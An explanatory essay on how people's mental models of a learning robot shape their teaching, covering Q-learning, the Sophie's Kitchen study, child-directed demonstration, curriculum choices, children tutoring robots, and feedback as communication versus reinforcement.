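# How people picture a learning robot, and how that picture shapes their teaching

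## The teacher's beliefs about a learning robot

Robot teaching means changing what a robot does by interacting with it, without rewriting its program. The teacher is the person who does this, usually someone with no background in robotics. The learner is the robot, or a simulated character in its place. People are interested in robot teaching because homes and the people in them differ, so no manufacturer can program every chore in advance. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), for example, people without robotics expertise choose their own household tasks and demonstrate them to a robot in a realistic home.

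Teachers form an idea of how a robot learns from what they see it do and what they already believed about robots, because they cannot watch its program at work. This idea guides what they do next. For example, they repeat a correction if they think the robot missed it and move on if they think the robot learned it. If their idea is wrong, they may waste effort or train a behavior that nobody wanted.

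### How a person teaches a robot

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people recordings of a simulated cleaning robot as it learned its way around a floor of eight by eight tiles, with vases to avoid, two patches of dirt to clean and an exit to reach. They asked each person how they would help the robot learn.

In a simple version of that room, a *state* is the robot's situation as its program represents it, which consists of the tile it stands on and the remaining patches of dirt. An *action* is a move to a neighboring tile. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward* is a number the program receives after an action. Hilpert and colleagues set the reward at +1 for each patch of dirt, given once, and +1 for the exit. One could add −1 for hitting a vase.

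A robot that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to cross an empty floor, so the program must also count later rewards. It multiplies a reward by the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. If the discount rate is 0.75 and the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching an exit three moves away, the first move is worth 0.75 × 0.75 × 1, or about 0.56. This is the move's *action value*, the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes this action in this state and chooses well from then on.

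At the start the robot does not have the right action values. It has to estimate them by trial and error, which is the business of reinforcement learning. A standard method, Q-learning, corrects one estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the current estimate for action a in state s, r is the reward that followed, γ is the discount rate, and "max Q(s′, a′)" is the best estimate available in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence. Suppose α is 0.3, γ is 0.75, every estimate starts at zero, and the robot reaches the exit by chance. The estimate for its last move rises to 0.3. The estimate for the move before that stays at zero, because the estimates for the next tile were still zero when the robot made that move. If the robot takes the same route again, the estimate for the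 earlier move rises to 0.0675 and the estimate for the last one to 0.51. The effect of a success spreads backward one tile per run. To an onlooker, the robot seems to wander for many runs and then rather suddenly to know where it is going.

A person can take part in this process by giving *evaluative feedback*, which is reward or punishment in response to what the robot did. One of Hilpert's participants wanted to praise the robot whenever it turned toward the mess. In the simplest design, the teacher presses a button and the program treats the press as part of r. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* that a program may treat an evaluation as a reward, as a target to predict, or as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the robot's current policy. The robot learns differently in each case, even though the teacher does the same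 thing.

The other main way to teach a robot is *demonstration*, an example of the desired behavior that the teacher performs or guides. The teacher may steer the robot with a joystick, move its arm by hand, or do the task in front of a camera. For the learner, a demonstration is a set of pairs, each containing a state and the action the teacher took there. Another of Hilpert's participants described a route of this kind for the cleaning robot: "travel along one axis to the edge of the space then move down". Demonstration shows the robot what to do, whereas evaluation only grades what it has done, but a demonstration covers only the states the teacher passed through, and the teacher must be able to do the task. Evaluation is easy to give but, as Baraka and colleagues point out, it often lacks specific guidance, and different people (or one person whose attention drifts) may grade the same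 action differently.

### The mental model of the learner

Psychologists use the term *mental model* for the internal picture a person uses to interpret something and predict what it will do. For robots, *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) includes beliefs about what the machine can do and the principles it operates on. A teacher's mental model of the learner is narrower, consisting of beliefs about what the robot perceives, what it already knows, what it infers from a teaching act, and when it updates. A mental model mismatch is the difference between these beliefs and how the learner works. A teacher can be right about one of the four and badly wrong about another, so it is useful to consider them separately.

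A teacher who points at a vase while scolding the robot assumes that the robot can see the finger and connect it with the vase. The simple cleaning robot can do neither. Its program receives only a number, which it attaches to the move the robot just made.

Beliefs about prior knowledge are harder to notice, because much of what people know about a room seems too obvious to mention. Some of Hilpert's participants did notice. One wanted to give the robot the ability to map the room, and another wanted to let it know where the dirt and the vase were. Both proposals would suit a new human colleague better than a tabular Q-learning robot, which keeps a separate estimate for each pair of state and action. The robot has no place to store a map, and nothing in its table marks a vase as fragile or as furniture.

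A teacher can also badly misjudge what the same robot infers from praise. Someone who praises it for turning toward the dirt may mean that it should look for dirt. The program only raises its estimate for that move on that tile, so the robot learns nothing about what to do on the neighboring tile. A different learner that can generalize might draw the broader lesson from the same praise, so the teacher cannot work out what a robot has learned from the praise alone.

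Teachers also have expectations about when a robot learns. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) sorts teaching set-ups by how tightly the robot's updates follow the interaction. From loosest to tightest, the robot does not learn from the session at all, updates once after it ends, updates at milestones such as the end of a hallway, or updates continuously. Dallas and colleagues argue that human teaching leads people to expect continuous updates, and that people judge whether learning has happened by what they can see. They applied the scale to 20 published studies. In some, the robot learned nothing, but its scripted movements, gaze and responsiveness made it appear to adapt, and teachers changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it. A teacher can also miss learning that is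 happening, since a robot may update at every step before the change is large enough to notice.

The review is preliminary, and one weakness is that Dallas and colleagues inferred what teachers believed from how each study conveyed the robot's updates to them, rather than asking them. Still, people who exaggerate their movements for a robot that cannot learn from them presumably think it can.

*Singing the Body Electric* (2024) reports that people form mental models of a robot before they interact with it and revise them with use, but may still keep wrong ones. For instance, they expect robots that speak to be better at handling objects, though the two abilities have no technical connection. *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) warns that a human-like design may lead people to assume that the robot also learns as humans do.

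*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human mental states or capacities to something that is not human. A teacher anthropomorphizes a cleaning robot if she believes that scolding has discouraged it. A teacher who thinks a learning robot can only play back what it was shown is just as mistaken, though she is not anthropomorphizing it.

### Trust, liking and knowledge of the task

A teacher's mental model is easy to confuse with other things that researchers measure in the same studies, such as trust. A participant in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) said that "understanding how the robot learns from past mistakes would help me trust it more." This participant expected understanding to increase trust, but a teacher who understands exactly how the cleaning robot learns may for that reason not trust it near the vases.

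Liking the robot is also different from having an accurate model of it, and may even work against one. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why robots should be technical* that robots that imitate human behavior may please users and win their acceptance while making it harder for them to anticipate what the robot can do. Showing that users are happy with a robot therefore does not show that they understand it.

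Skill at the task doesn't help teachers much in understanding the robot either. Baraka and colleagues assume a teacher who knows how to do the job but need not know anything about robotics, machine learning or teaching. For example, someone who keeps a very clean kitchen may have no idea how a robot interprets the word "good".

Richter and colleagues also distinguish the teacher's mental model from the teacher's intention. An intention is the aim of a particular act, such as getting the robot to recognize unique shapes. The mental model is the broader set of beliefs that makes the act seem like a sensible way to reach that aim. Researchers can ask people about either or infer it from their behavior. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) had people steer an avatar past a virtual agent and found that the moves they chose partly revealed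 what they believed about the agent. Much of the evidence on robot teaching is also inferred from behavior.

### Sophie's Kitchen

An early experiment by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal drew attention to what teachers believe. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), they tested engineers' largely unexamined assumption that a reward from a person is the same sort of thing as a reward from the environment. They built a video game in which a simulated robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake.

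Sophie stands in a kitchen that has a shelf, a table, an oven, flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. It can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use one object on another. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which bring a reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the beginning. Sophie learns through a standard Q-learning program with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.75, the same figures as in the cleaning example above.

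Eighteen people from the campus community took part. On average they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, with a wide spread. At any moment they could use the mouse to send Sophie a message from −1 (a red box) to +1 (a green one), but they could not tell it what to do or act on its behalf. The instructions said that clicking on an object would make the message about that object, but the program ignored the object and treated every message as an ordinary reward. Participants trained Sophie for as long as they liked, and all but one succeeded. They were paid $5 to $10, depending on how well Sophie then baked alone.

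The ratio of rewards to actions averaged 0.77 and rose over the first three quarters of training, until many participants were giving about one reward per action or more. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire of giving feedback, and they attributed the rise to a change in participants' mental model of Sophie. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping even when Sophie showed no immediate response. Many described Sophie as a learner that improves in stages. This is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside, for the reason the cleaning robot's arithmetic shows, and participants reached it without anyone explaining the algorithm.

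The second piece of evidence is that many participants tried sending messages about objects early on but had largely stopped by the last quarter of training. Many correctly said in the interview that these messages did not seem to be working.

The rising rate of reward is weaker evidence than the abandoned object messages. The rate may have risen because people became quicker with the mouse, or because Sophie did more that deserved a reward. The study had no comparison group, such as one with a character that never improved, to tell these explanations apart. Thomaz and colleagues call the support from the interviews anecdotal, and Thomaz's description of the procedure shows that the interviews were casual conversations without set questions. A software error also interrupted four participants, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people. The abandoned object messages are harder to explain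 in other ways, because the experimenters had planted a false belief about what the learner perceives and participants came to act more in line with the truth.

The instructions also told participants that Sophie had "a mind of its own", which may have led them to believe it did. The study is therefore a poor test of whether people would believe this unprompted. It is better evidence that teachers revise their beliefs during a lesson.

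More accurate beliefs did not always lead to better teaching. Thomaz and colleagues note that Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, but these teachers gave more rewards as time went on. They understood that their rewards worked and that progress came in jumps, but not when in training the rewards would help most.

Thomaz and Breazeal extended the work in a 2008 journal article. According to MacQuarrie (2012), four further experiments changed what the teacher could send or how Sophie behaved, and in one, Sophie gazed at objects before acting on them.

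The projects that were then scattered now belong to a field called human-interactive robot learning. Baraka and 18 co-authors worked out its definition during and after three workshops, basing it on four minimal assumptions: at least one robot interacts with at least one person; the robot's performance on a task improves because of the interaction; the person's actions influence the robot; and the robot's actions influence the person's input. The last assumption excludes much robot learning, including any system that trains only on a fixed set of demonstrations. It also makes the teacher's reaction to the robot, which Thomaz and colleagues had noticed in their reward counts, part of what the field studies.

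Baraka and colleagues list compatible mental models among the field's open problems. They write that people often form anthropomorphic models of a robot, influenced by the media, earlier experience, and how the robot looks and behaves. They also list how humans teach robots as an open question, but they note one recurring observation. Teachers tend to use the strategies they would use with children, and they adjust what they offer to the learner's current level of understanding.

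## Teaching robots as one teaches children: speech, movement and steps

Vollmer, Lohan and colleagues (2009), in *People modify their tutoring behavior in robot-directed interaction for action learning*, note that researchers who model robots on child development tend to assume that people treat a robot much like an infant. An obvious test is to have people teach the same thing to a robot and a child. The comparison should also include an adult learner, because someone who slows down for a robot may slow down for any beginner.

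### How adults speak and move for children

When adults speak to small children, they use a wider range of pitch, pause more often and put more emotion into their voices, usually without planning to. Researchers call this child-directed speech, or motherese. The pauses and changes of pitch may help a child hear where phrases begin and end. Child-directed movement, or motionese, is the equivalent in action. An adult showing an infant how to stack cups will typically move more slowly, make larger movements, pause more, come closer and repeat parts of the action. Vollmer and colleagues list a third element of tutoring, contingency, meaning that what the adult does depends on what the child has just done.

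Researchers can measure pitch and pauses from a sound recording and count words from a transcript. Movement takes more equipment. Herberg, Saylor and colleagues (2008), in *Audience-Contingent Variation in Action Demonstrations for Humans and Computers*, strapped magnetic sensors to people's wrists and recorded the position of each hand about 30 times a second. They counted a hand as paused when it moved at less than about two inches a second, and everything between two pauses as one movement. They then calculated five figures:

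- velocity, the average speed of the hand during a movement
- pace, the time the hand spent moving divided by the time it spent paused
- path length, the distance the hand covered in each movement
- path efficiency, the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the path length
- pause abruptness, how sharply the hand slowed in the last fifth of a second before it stopped

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance between two points divided by the length of the path taken, so a hand that carries a ring to a tube 30 centimeters away along a 40-centimeter arc has a path efficiency of 0.75. Herberg and colleagues expected that slow, roundabout movements with long pauses and sudden stops would help an observer see where one step ends and another starts.

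Whether adults make larger movements for children depends on the measure. Herberg and colleagues found a weak tendency toward wider, more curved movements for a toddler than for an adult, but they report that Rohlfing and Jungmann, using a similar measure, found smaller movements for infants. Herberg and colleagues suspect that the earlier figures included pointing and other gestures, which are short and would lower the average.

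Nagai, Muhl and Rohlfing (2008), in *Toward Designing a Robot that Learns Actions from Parental Demonstrations*, asked what a learner with no knowledge of the task would look at. Their program compares each part of a video image with its surroundings in color, brightness, edge direction, flicker and motion, and picks out whatever stands out most. It does not recognize objects such as cups or hands. The researchers filmed 15 parents putting three colored cups into a fourth, first for their own infant of 8 to 11 months and then for an adult, and ran the program on the recordings.

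In the two seconds before the first cup moved, the program attended to the cups more often when the parent was facing the infant. Many parents had stopped moving to check that the infant was watching, so the bright cups were the most conspicuous things in view. Others picked a cup up and shook it. During the task, the program attended more to the parent's face in the infant recordings, because parents stopped their hands just before or after putting one cup into another and spoke or made a face. With the adult, they carried on without stopping. A pause can therefore direct a learner's attention by removing a distracting movement, even if the learner understands nothing about the action. Every parent demonstrated to the adult second, so some of the difference may come from practice or boredom with the cups.

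### The same lesson for a robot

Nagai and colleagues then used the attention program to control a simulated robot on a screen, so that it looked at whatever was most conspicuous in front of its camera. They expected the robot to seem infant-like and people to teach it as parents do. Twenty-two people who didn't know how it worked, 16 of them computer science students, showed it how to stack the cups. Some watched closely where the robot was looking and adjusted their movements so that it could follow. They moved nearer and held an object up to it. Nagai (2009) later described the changes as similar to those in parents' demonstrations.

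This evidence is suggestive at best. The experimenters designed the session to study distraction, analysed it qualitatively, and gave no count beyond "some participants". Holding a cup closer to a camera that seems to have lost track of it also makes sense whatever one thinks of the robot.

In a closer comparison, however, *Mindful tutors* (Fischer, Foth and colleagues, 2011) found considerable differences between how people taught infants and how they taught a robot. Parents explained to their infants, who could not yet talk, how to use some everyday objects, and other participants explained the same objects to a simulated robot. The two groups differed on almost every measure of their speech and demonstrations. The learner may not account for the whole difference, because the infants' teachers were their own parents and the robot's were strangers to it. But if people simply taught robots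 the way they teach infants, the two groups should have had much more in common.

In *Is talking to a simulated robot like talking to a child?* (2011), Fischer and colleagues compared speech to a simulated robot with speech to children of four age groups, and suggested that the participants may have had an older child in mind. This is a reasonable worry. People talk differently to a ten-month-old than to a six-year-old, so it is hard to test the claim that people talk to robots as they do to children without specifying an age.

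One feature of child-directed speech, an emotional tone of voice, does turn up readily with robots. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, adults talked to a robotic dinosaur while it chose toy buildings to knock down. Without a script or prompting, they spoke with intense emotion, and what they said varied with how well the dinosaur had been doing. They often spoke before it had finished an action. People who speak this way to a toy dinosaur might still speak quite flatly to an industrial arm.

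### Demonstrating to a toddler, an adult and a computer

A robot's behavior makes these comparisons difficult. If it looks away at the wrong moment, the teacher may be reacting to that rather than acting on a general belief about robots. Herberg and colleagues avoided this problem by using pictures in place of actual learners. They asked 36 adults to demonstrate three tasks to the pictures: sorting colored cards, tying a shoe, and solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves rings between tubes without putting a larger ring on a smaller one.

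One picture was of a three-year-old called Mikey. Another was of Popol, an adult from the Yanomami, an Amazonian people. The experimenters described Popol as unfamiliar with Western culture so that participants would not assume he could already tie a shoe. The third picture showed a computer with a camera, which could supposedly use a robotic arm hanging from the ceiling. Participants were not allowed to speak. They demonstrated each task to all three pictures, in varying order, before going on to the next.

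Herberg and colleagues counted how often people looked at the picture, pointed, smiled, repeated themselves and made deliberate mistakes. The deliberate mistakes usually came with a shake of the head. People did these things at a clearly higher rate for the toddler and the adult than for the computer, and they smiled more for the toddler than for the adult.

None of these actions is part of the task, and a learner has to work out why the teacher is doing them. Someone who repeats a step in tying a shoe means that the step is important, not that the learner should do it twice. A learner that merely copies would repeat the step, and would also copy a deliberate mistake. So when people taught the computer, they left out what such a learner would have misunderstood. This is good teaching if the computer can only copy, but poor teaching if it can learn from pointing or from seeing a difficult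 step again.

The hand movements only partly matched the predictions. As Herberg and colleagues expected, participants made longer movements for the computer than for the two people taken together, and stopped more abruptly. But participants also moved faster for the computer, not slower as predicted. One explanation Herberg and colleagues offer is that participants were partly imitating how they thought a machine would move. The overall difference in movement fell just short of statistical significance, and the figures cover only the first ten seconds of each demonstration.

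The detailed results suggest that the computer does not belong on a scale from adult to toddler. Movements for the computer were longer than those for the adult, but not reliably longer than those for the toddler. Stops were more abrupt for the computer than for the toddler, but not reliably more abrupt than for the adult. Movements for the computer also differed in speed from those for both the adult and the toddler. Taken with the results of Fischer and colleagues, this suggests that people may have a separate way of teaching machines. It shares some features with teaching a child (larger movements, and in livelier settings an emotional voice and objects held up close) but lacks others, such as smiles, pointing and slower hand movements. Linguists call a style of speech fitted to a kind of listener a register, and the paper by Fischer and colleagues includes the keyword "robotese", a name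 for this possible register.

There are two reasons for caution about that conclusion. Participants saw the three pictures one after another and could easily guess that the experimenters wanted differences. Herberg and colleagues chose this design to make people think about how the audiences differed. In their pilot study, which did not use this design, only two of ten measures differed between a person and a computer.

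The other concerns the machine, since a computer with an arm on the ceiling is very unlike a child. Herberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Killingsworth, Saylor and Levin (2006) in which adults divided a filmed action into units for different audiences. They used larger units, closer to whole goals, for a person and for a humanlike robot than for a plain computer. Unit size was related to how far they thought the audience could have intentions, not to how competent they thought it was. A humanlike robot might therefore receive many of the pointing gestures and smiles that the computer did not.

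### Scaffolding

A slow, exaggerated demonstration may not help a learner who has already understood it, so good teachers of children change what they offer. Wood, Bruner and Ross called this *scaffolding* in a 1976 study of tutoring, meaning help that lets a child or novice do something they could not do alone. They listed six things a tutor does: getting the learner interested, reducing the task to what the learner can manage, keeping the learner on course, pointing out the features that matter, keeping frustration down, and demonstrating. The tutor does less of this as the learner improves.

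Some of the six are visible in the parents with the cups. Shaking a cup gets an infant interested, and pausing just before one cup goes into another points out the feature that matters. But those recordings cover a single short task, so they don't show whether parents withdraw their help. Pictures are worse, because a toddler in a picture can't get better at tying a shoe. An experiment on scaffolding needs a learner that improves and a teacher who can see the improvement.

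A robot can benefit when its teacher does adjust. Nagai and colleagues describe earlier work in which a robot learned joint attention, the ability to look where another person is looking. The caregiver applied a stricter standard as the robot became more accurate, and the robot learned faster and better than with a fixed standard. However, the teachers in that work were the robot's designers, who knew what it needed.

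### Easy examples first

Reducing a task to manageable steps often means starting with easy cases. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested whether people teach a robot this way, using a task simple enough to have a mathematically best answer.

Suppose a teacher wants a learner to know which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The objects lie in a row from the least graspable to the most. A learner who already knows that only an object's position in the row matters needs just two examples, the last object that is too big and the first that is not, because only one division of the row fits both. Computer scientists call the smallest number of examples that leaves a single possible answer the *teaching dimension*, which here is two. The lecture slides *A Computational Teaching Theory* compare this with two other ways of learning. A learner's error shrinks roughly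 as 1/*n* when it sees *n* random examples, and can halve with each question when it chooses its own, but with a good teacher two examples are enough.

In a rival approach, *curriculum learning*, the teacher moves from easy examples to hard ones, starting with the two ends of the row, say a toothbrush and a building, and working inward. Khan and colleagues mention that Japanese listeners learned to tell the English *r* from *l* better when the first examples were over-articulated.

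Thirty-one people, on average 21 years old, sorted photographs of objects along a ruler by how graspable the objects were and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then taught a humanlike robot by holding up one photograph at a time and telling it whether the object was graspable. Khan and colleagues asked them to use as few photographs as they felt necessary. Participants did not know that the robot learned nothing, though its gaze followed movement in the room.

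Nobody started at the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five somewhere in between. Participants used about eight cards on average. Khan and colleagues classed 14 people as starting with opposite extremes and moving inward, and another 14 as working along the row in one direction. The remaining three showed only graspable objects. All three were in the group that could talk freely, and they told the robot why each object was graspable, so they may have felt they had already given it the rule. When Khan and colleagues asked participants why they had not begun near the boundary, most said they wanted to start with clear examples.

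This wastes six cards if the learner knows only about graspability, but Khan and colleagues argue that participants may have had a different learner in mind. People notice many things about an object, such as its color, its shape and whether it is alive, and a teacher may assume, perhaps without realizing it, that the robot does too. Such a learner first has to discover which feature the lesson is about.

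In their model, this learner considers rules that each use one feature and a cut-off point. After every example, it discards the rules that the example contradicts and picks one of the remaining rules at random. All features run from 0 to 1, and the true rule is that an object is graspable if it scores more than ½ on the first. The teacher shows one graspable object, with a score of *a*, and one that is not graspable, with a score of *b*.

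On the first feature, every cut-off between *b* and *a* survives, so the surviving range has a length of *a* − *b*. If the learner picks a cut-off from this range, it will misjudge only the objects that lie between its cut-off and ½. But on every other feature, the cut-offs between the two objects' scores survive as well, because by accident the two objects differ there too. Let *c* be the total length of these accidental ranges. A rule drawn from them has nothing to do with graspability and is wrong half the time. Averaging over all the surviving rules gives the learner's expected error on a new object:

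R = [ (½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c ] / [ 2(a − b + c) ]

When there are no other features, *c* is 0. Three irrelevant features with random scores make *c* about 1 on average. The formula then gives these expected errors after two cards:

| First two cards | No irrelevant features (c = 0) | About three irrelevant features (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the boundary (0.51 and 0.49) | 0.5% | 49% |
| The two extremes (1 and 0) | 25% | 37.5% |

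Two objects just on either side of the boundary between graspable and not graspable are almost equally graspable, but they happen to differ much more in, say, color. If a learner has to find the relevant feature, nearly all the rules that fit this pair will therefore use the wrong one. The most and least graspable objects differ as much as possible in graspability, so a larger share of the rules that fit them use the correct feature. A learner with only one feature doesn't have to find the relevant one, and the extreme pair just leaves it with a wide range of possible cut-offs.

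The formula also accounts for the movement inward. Each new card rules out more of the irrelevant rules, which lowers *c* and moves the best pair closer to the boundary. This is one way the same teaching can be right for one learner and wrong for another. The teacher can only choose well by knowing which features the robot represents.

The argument shows that starting with extremes can be rational, but not that people do it for this reason. Khan and colleagues never asked participants how many features they thought the robot could see, and the model gives no particular reason to work steadily along the row, as 14 people did. The benefit is also small when there are many features. With about 30 irrelevant ones, the formula gives an error of 48% for the extremes and 50% for the boundary pair, and it is hard to imagine anyone choosing how to teach based on a difference of two percentage points.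 A habit of starting with clear cases, learned from teaching people, would lead to the same first card.

The experiment also cannot show whether people adjust the steps to the learner, because the robot gave no sign of success or failure. Participants had to decide for themselves when it was ready for a harder card.

### Children as teachers

Children also teach robots, often in schools, where the child is usually meant to learn by explaining. Two papers describe a Swedish experiment in which ten pupils aged 12 or 13 each taught a mathematics game to a robot and to a child three years younger, on different days. Half began with the robot. In each round the two players had to find a pair of cards, one from each hand, that added up to a given number.

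*Children's learning-by-teaching with a social robot versus a younger child* (Pareto, Ekström and Serholt, 2022) analyzed the recordings of six of the older pupils. They did about equally well at the game with either partner, but taught the two very differently. The older pupil spoke first in 86% of rounds with the younger child and in about 19% with the robot. The younger child took part in 88% of the decisions about which card to play, and the robot in fewer than half. On average, the older pupils made about 44 explanatory remarks to the child and six to the robot.

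They also gave the younger child the kind of scaffolding that Wood, Bruner and Ross described. One pupil ruled out some of the cards and asked the child to choose from the remaining four. Another played the first card and left the second to the child.

Much of this difference comes from the robot's design. It was a Pepper, a humanoid robot programmed to ask questions, and it asked 104 across the six sessions, while the younger children asked four. A pupil who is busy answering has less need to volunteer an explanation. The robot could also recognize only certain keywords. Some pupils began by explaining things to it at length, as they did to the child, then switched to short phrases. All of them had met the robot before and knew something of its limits. These pupils seem to have started by teaching the robot as they would a person and changed their approach when that failed, which is a sign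 of a fairly accurate mental model of the learner.

The order in which the older pupils taught the robot and the younger child had an odd effect. They chose a card without consulting the younger child on only 16 occasions, and 15 of these involved pupils who had taught the robot first. Pareto and colleagues suggest that these pupils had got used to ignoring the robot and went on to ignore the child. With six pupils, one or two bossy ones could have produced the same figure. Still, the result is a hint that habits can pass from teaching robots to teaching children, whereas discussions of this subject nearly always assume the reverse.

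In *Comparing a Robot Tutee to a Human Tutee in a Learning-By-Teaching Scenario* (Serholt, Ekström and colleagues, 2022), all ten pupils rated their sessions teaching a robot and teaching a child. They found the child easier to communicate and work with, and felt they needed more help from their own teacher with the robot. They enjoyed the two sessions about equally and thought the robot had learned about as much as the child.

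That last judgment may be unreliable. Serholt and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which children aged seven to nine spent four sessions teaching a robot to write. Some of the robots improved and others did not, but the children thought all of them were progressing equally well. A teacher who sees progress whether or not there is any has no reason to change the lesson and cannot know when to withdraw help. This weakens the case for expecting children to scaffold a robot, even if they can scaffold each other.

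Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, gave children a much narrower job. In a British primary school, pupils aged eight and nine watched a small humanoid robot answer multiple-choice questions in French and pressed a button to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. The robot began by guessing and learned from these marks alone. Its program used this rule:

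Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ h − Q(s, a) ]

Here *s* is the question, *a* is the answer the robot chose, and *h* is the child's mark, +1 or −1. The learning rate α plays the same role as in the cleaning robot's Q-learning, but this rule has no term for what happens next. The robot applies each mark only to the answer just given, not to earlier ones, which suits a quiz and fits what a child marking one would expect.

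The 53 children whose data Tarakli and colleagues could use marked the robot's answers correctly 89% of the time for the names of body parts and 74% of the time for grammar, where the robot had to sort words into masculine, feminine and plural. Pressing the buttons at random would be right half the time. The children had had a lesson on the material two days earlier and had practiced with the buttons the week before, so these figures reflect their French as much as their teaching. Accuracy in grammar varied widely from child to child.

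A wrong mark matters more here than one would expect from the percentages. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. If a child marks a wrong answer as correct, the robot's estimate for it rises to 0.5, above those for untried answers, and the robot will give the same wrong answer the next time. If the child then marks it as incorrect, the estimate falls to −0.25 and the robot can try another answer. But a session had only 15 questions for five body parts or six grammatical words, so each came up about three times at most on average, which left few chances to correct a mistake.

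Teaching may have helped the children remember the vocabulary. Two weeks later, those who had taught the robot the parts of the body scored on average 0.9 points higher than before the session, while those who had practiced alone on a tablet scored 1.7 points lower. There was no significant difference for grammar. In the vocabulary game, the robot also pointed to each part of the body, so the gesture may have helped the children remember, rather than the teaching.

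Tarakli and colleagues counted it as the child's error whenever a child pressed "correct" after the robot gave a wrong answer. Some of those presses may have been mistakes in French, but a child could also have pressed "correct" to encourage a robot that was doing badly.

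## Reward and punishment used as messages

A child may press "correct" to encourage a robot that has just given a wrong answer, but the robot's program doesn't use the press as encouragement. A similar mismatch can occur even when the teacher marks every action honestly. Someone who praises a dog for a step toward the house may mean that the step was right, or may be giving the dog a reason to take more steps like it. The difference hardly matters in a simple task such as pressing a lever, which the dog will end up doing either way. But in a task with several steps, a learner that treats praise as a comment on its actions can behave very differently from one that tries to collect as much praise as possible.

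Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used this difference to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. They compared two hypotheses. If people use feedback as reinforcement, they treat rewards and punishments as incentives, and set them so that a learner who wants the most reward will do the task. If people use feedback as communication, they reward an action to signal that it was correct and punish it to signal that it was incorrect, and they expect the learner to work out what the teacher wants. For example, parents who give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet might hope he will see the toilet as a way to get candy, or they might hope he will take the candy to mean that using the toilet is correct.

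The reinforcement view has a long history in psychology, where it influenced theories of parenting. Engineers adopted it when they first let people train machines, and Thomaz and colleagues set out to test this assumption with Sophie.

### Two kinds of learner

A reward-maximizing learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect as much of as possible. It ranks its actions by this value:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max_π E[ γ fₜ₊₁ + γ² fₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ, aₜ, π ]

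The lesson's steps are numbered by t. In state sₜ, the learner takes action aₜ, and the teacher responds with feedback fₜ, a number from −1 for the harshest punishment to +1 for the best reward. γ is the discount rate, E is the average the learner can expect, the vertical bar means "given", and π is the policy the learner follows afterward. "Max" means that this policy is assumed to be the best one. Q is the cleaning robot's action value with the teacher's feedback in place of the reward. In every state, the learner takes the action with the highest Q.

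An action-signaling learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy, which is the behavior the teacher wants. It begins with some idea of how likely each possible policy is, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(π* | hₜ) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × … × P(fₜ | sₜ, aₜ, π*)

π* is a candidate for the target policy, and hₜ is the history of the lesson, meaning every state, action and piece of feedback so far. P(π*) is the probability the learner gave this candidate before the lesson began. Each of the other factors is the probability that a teacher who wanted π* would give that feedback to that action in that state. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For each action, it then adds up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend it, and takes the action with the highest total.

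This learner needs an assumption about how teachers give feedback. In Ho and colleagues' program, the factor for feedback f is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action agrees with the candidate policy and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it does not. A full reward is then about 7.4 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. The formulas model two kinds of learner, not the teacher. They predict how each would respond to whatever feedback people give, and so which could learn from it.

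### A dog one step from the house

Suppose a dog stands on the last tile of a path, one step from the house its owner wants it to enter. She gives it a reward of 1 for each step forward along the path and −0.25 for each step back. Entering the house also earns 1 and ends the episode. The discount rate is 0.9.

A reward-maximizing dog can go in and collect 1. Or it can step back, losing 0.25, and step forward again for a reward of 1, which is worth 0.9 because it comes one step later. It is then where it started, two steps later, and can do the same again. If V is the value of going back and forth forever,

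V = −0.25 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × V

so V = 0.65 / 0.19, or about 3.42. This is much better than 1, so the dog never goes in. The owner has praised every correct step and punished every incorrect one, and has taught the dog to pace.

If the penalty for stepping back is p, pacing is worth (0.9 − p) / 0.19. This falls below 1 only when p is more than 0.71, nearly three times the penalty she chose. She could also keep the penalty and either cut the reward for a forward step to less than about 0.49 or make the house worth more than 3.42. None of these changes is an obvious choice when the dog is one step from success.

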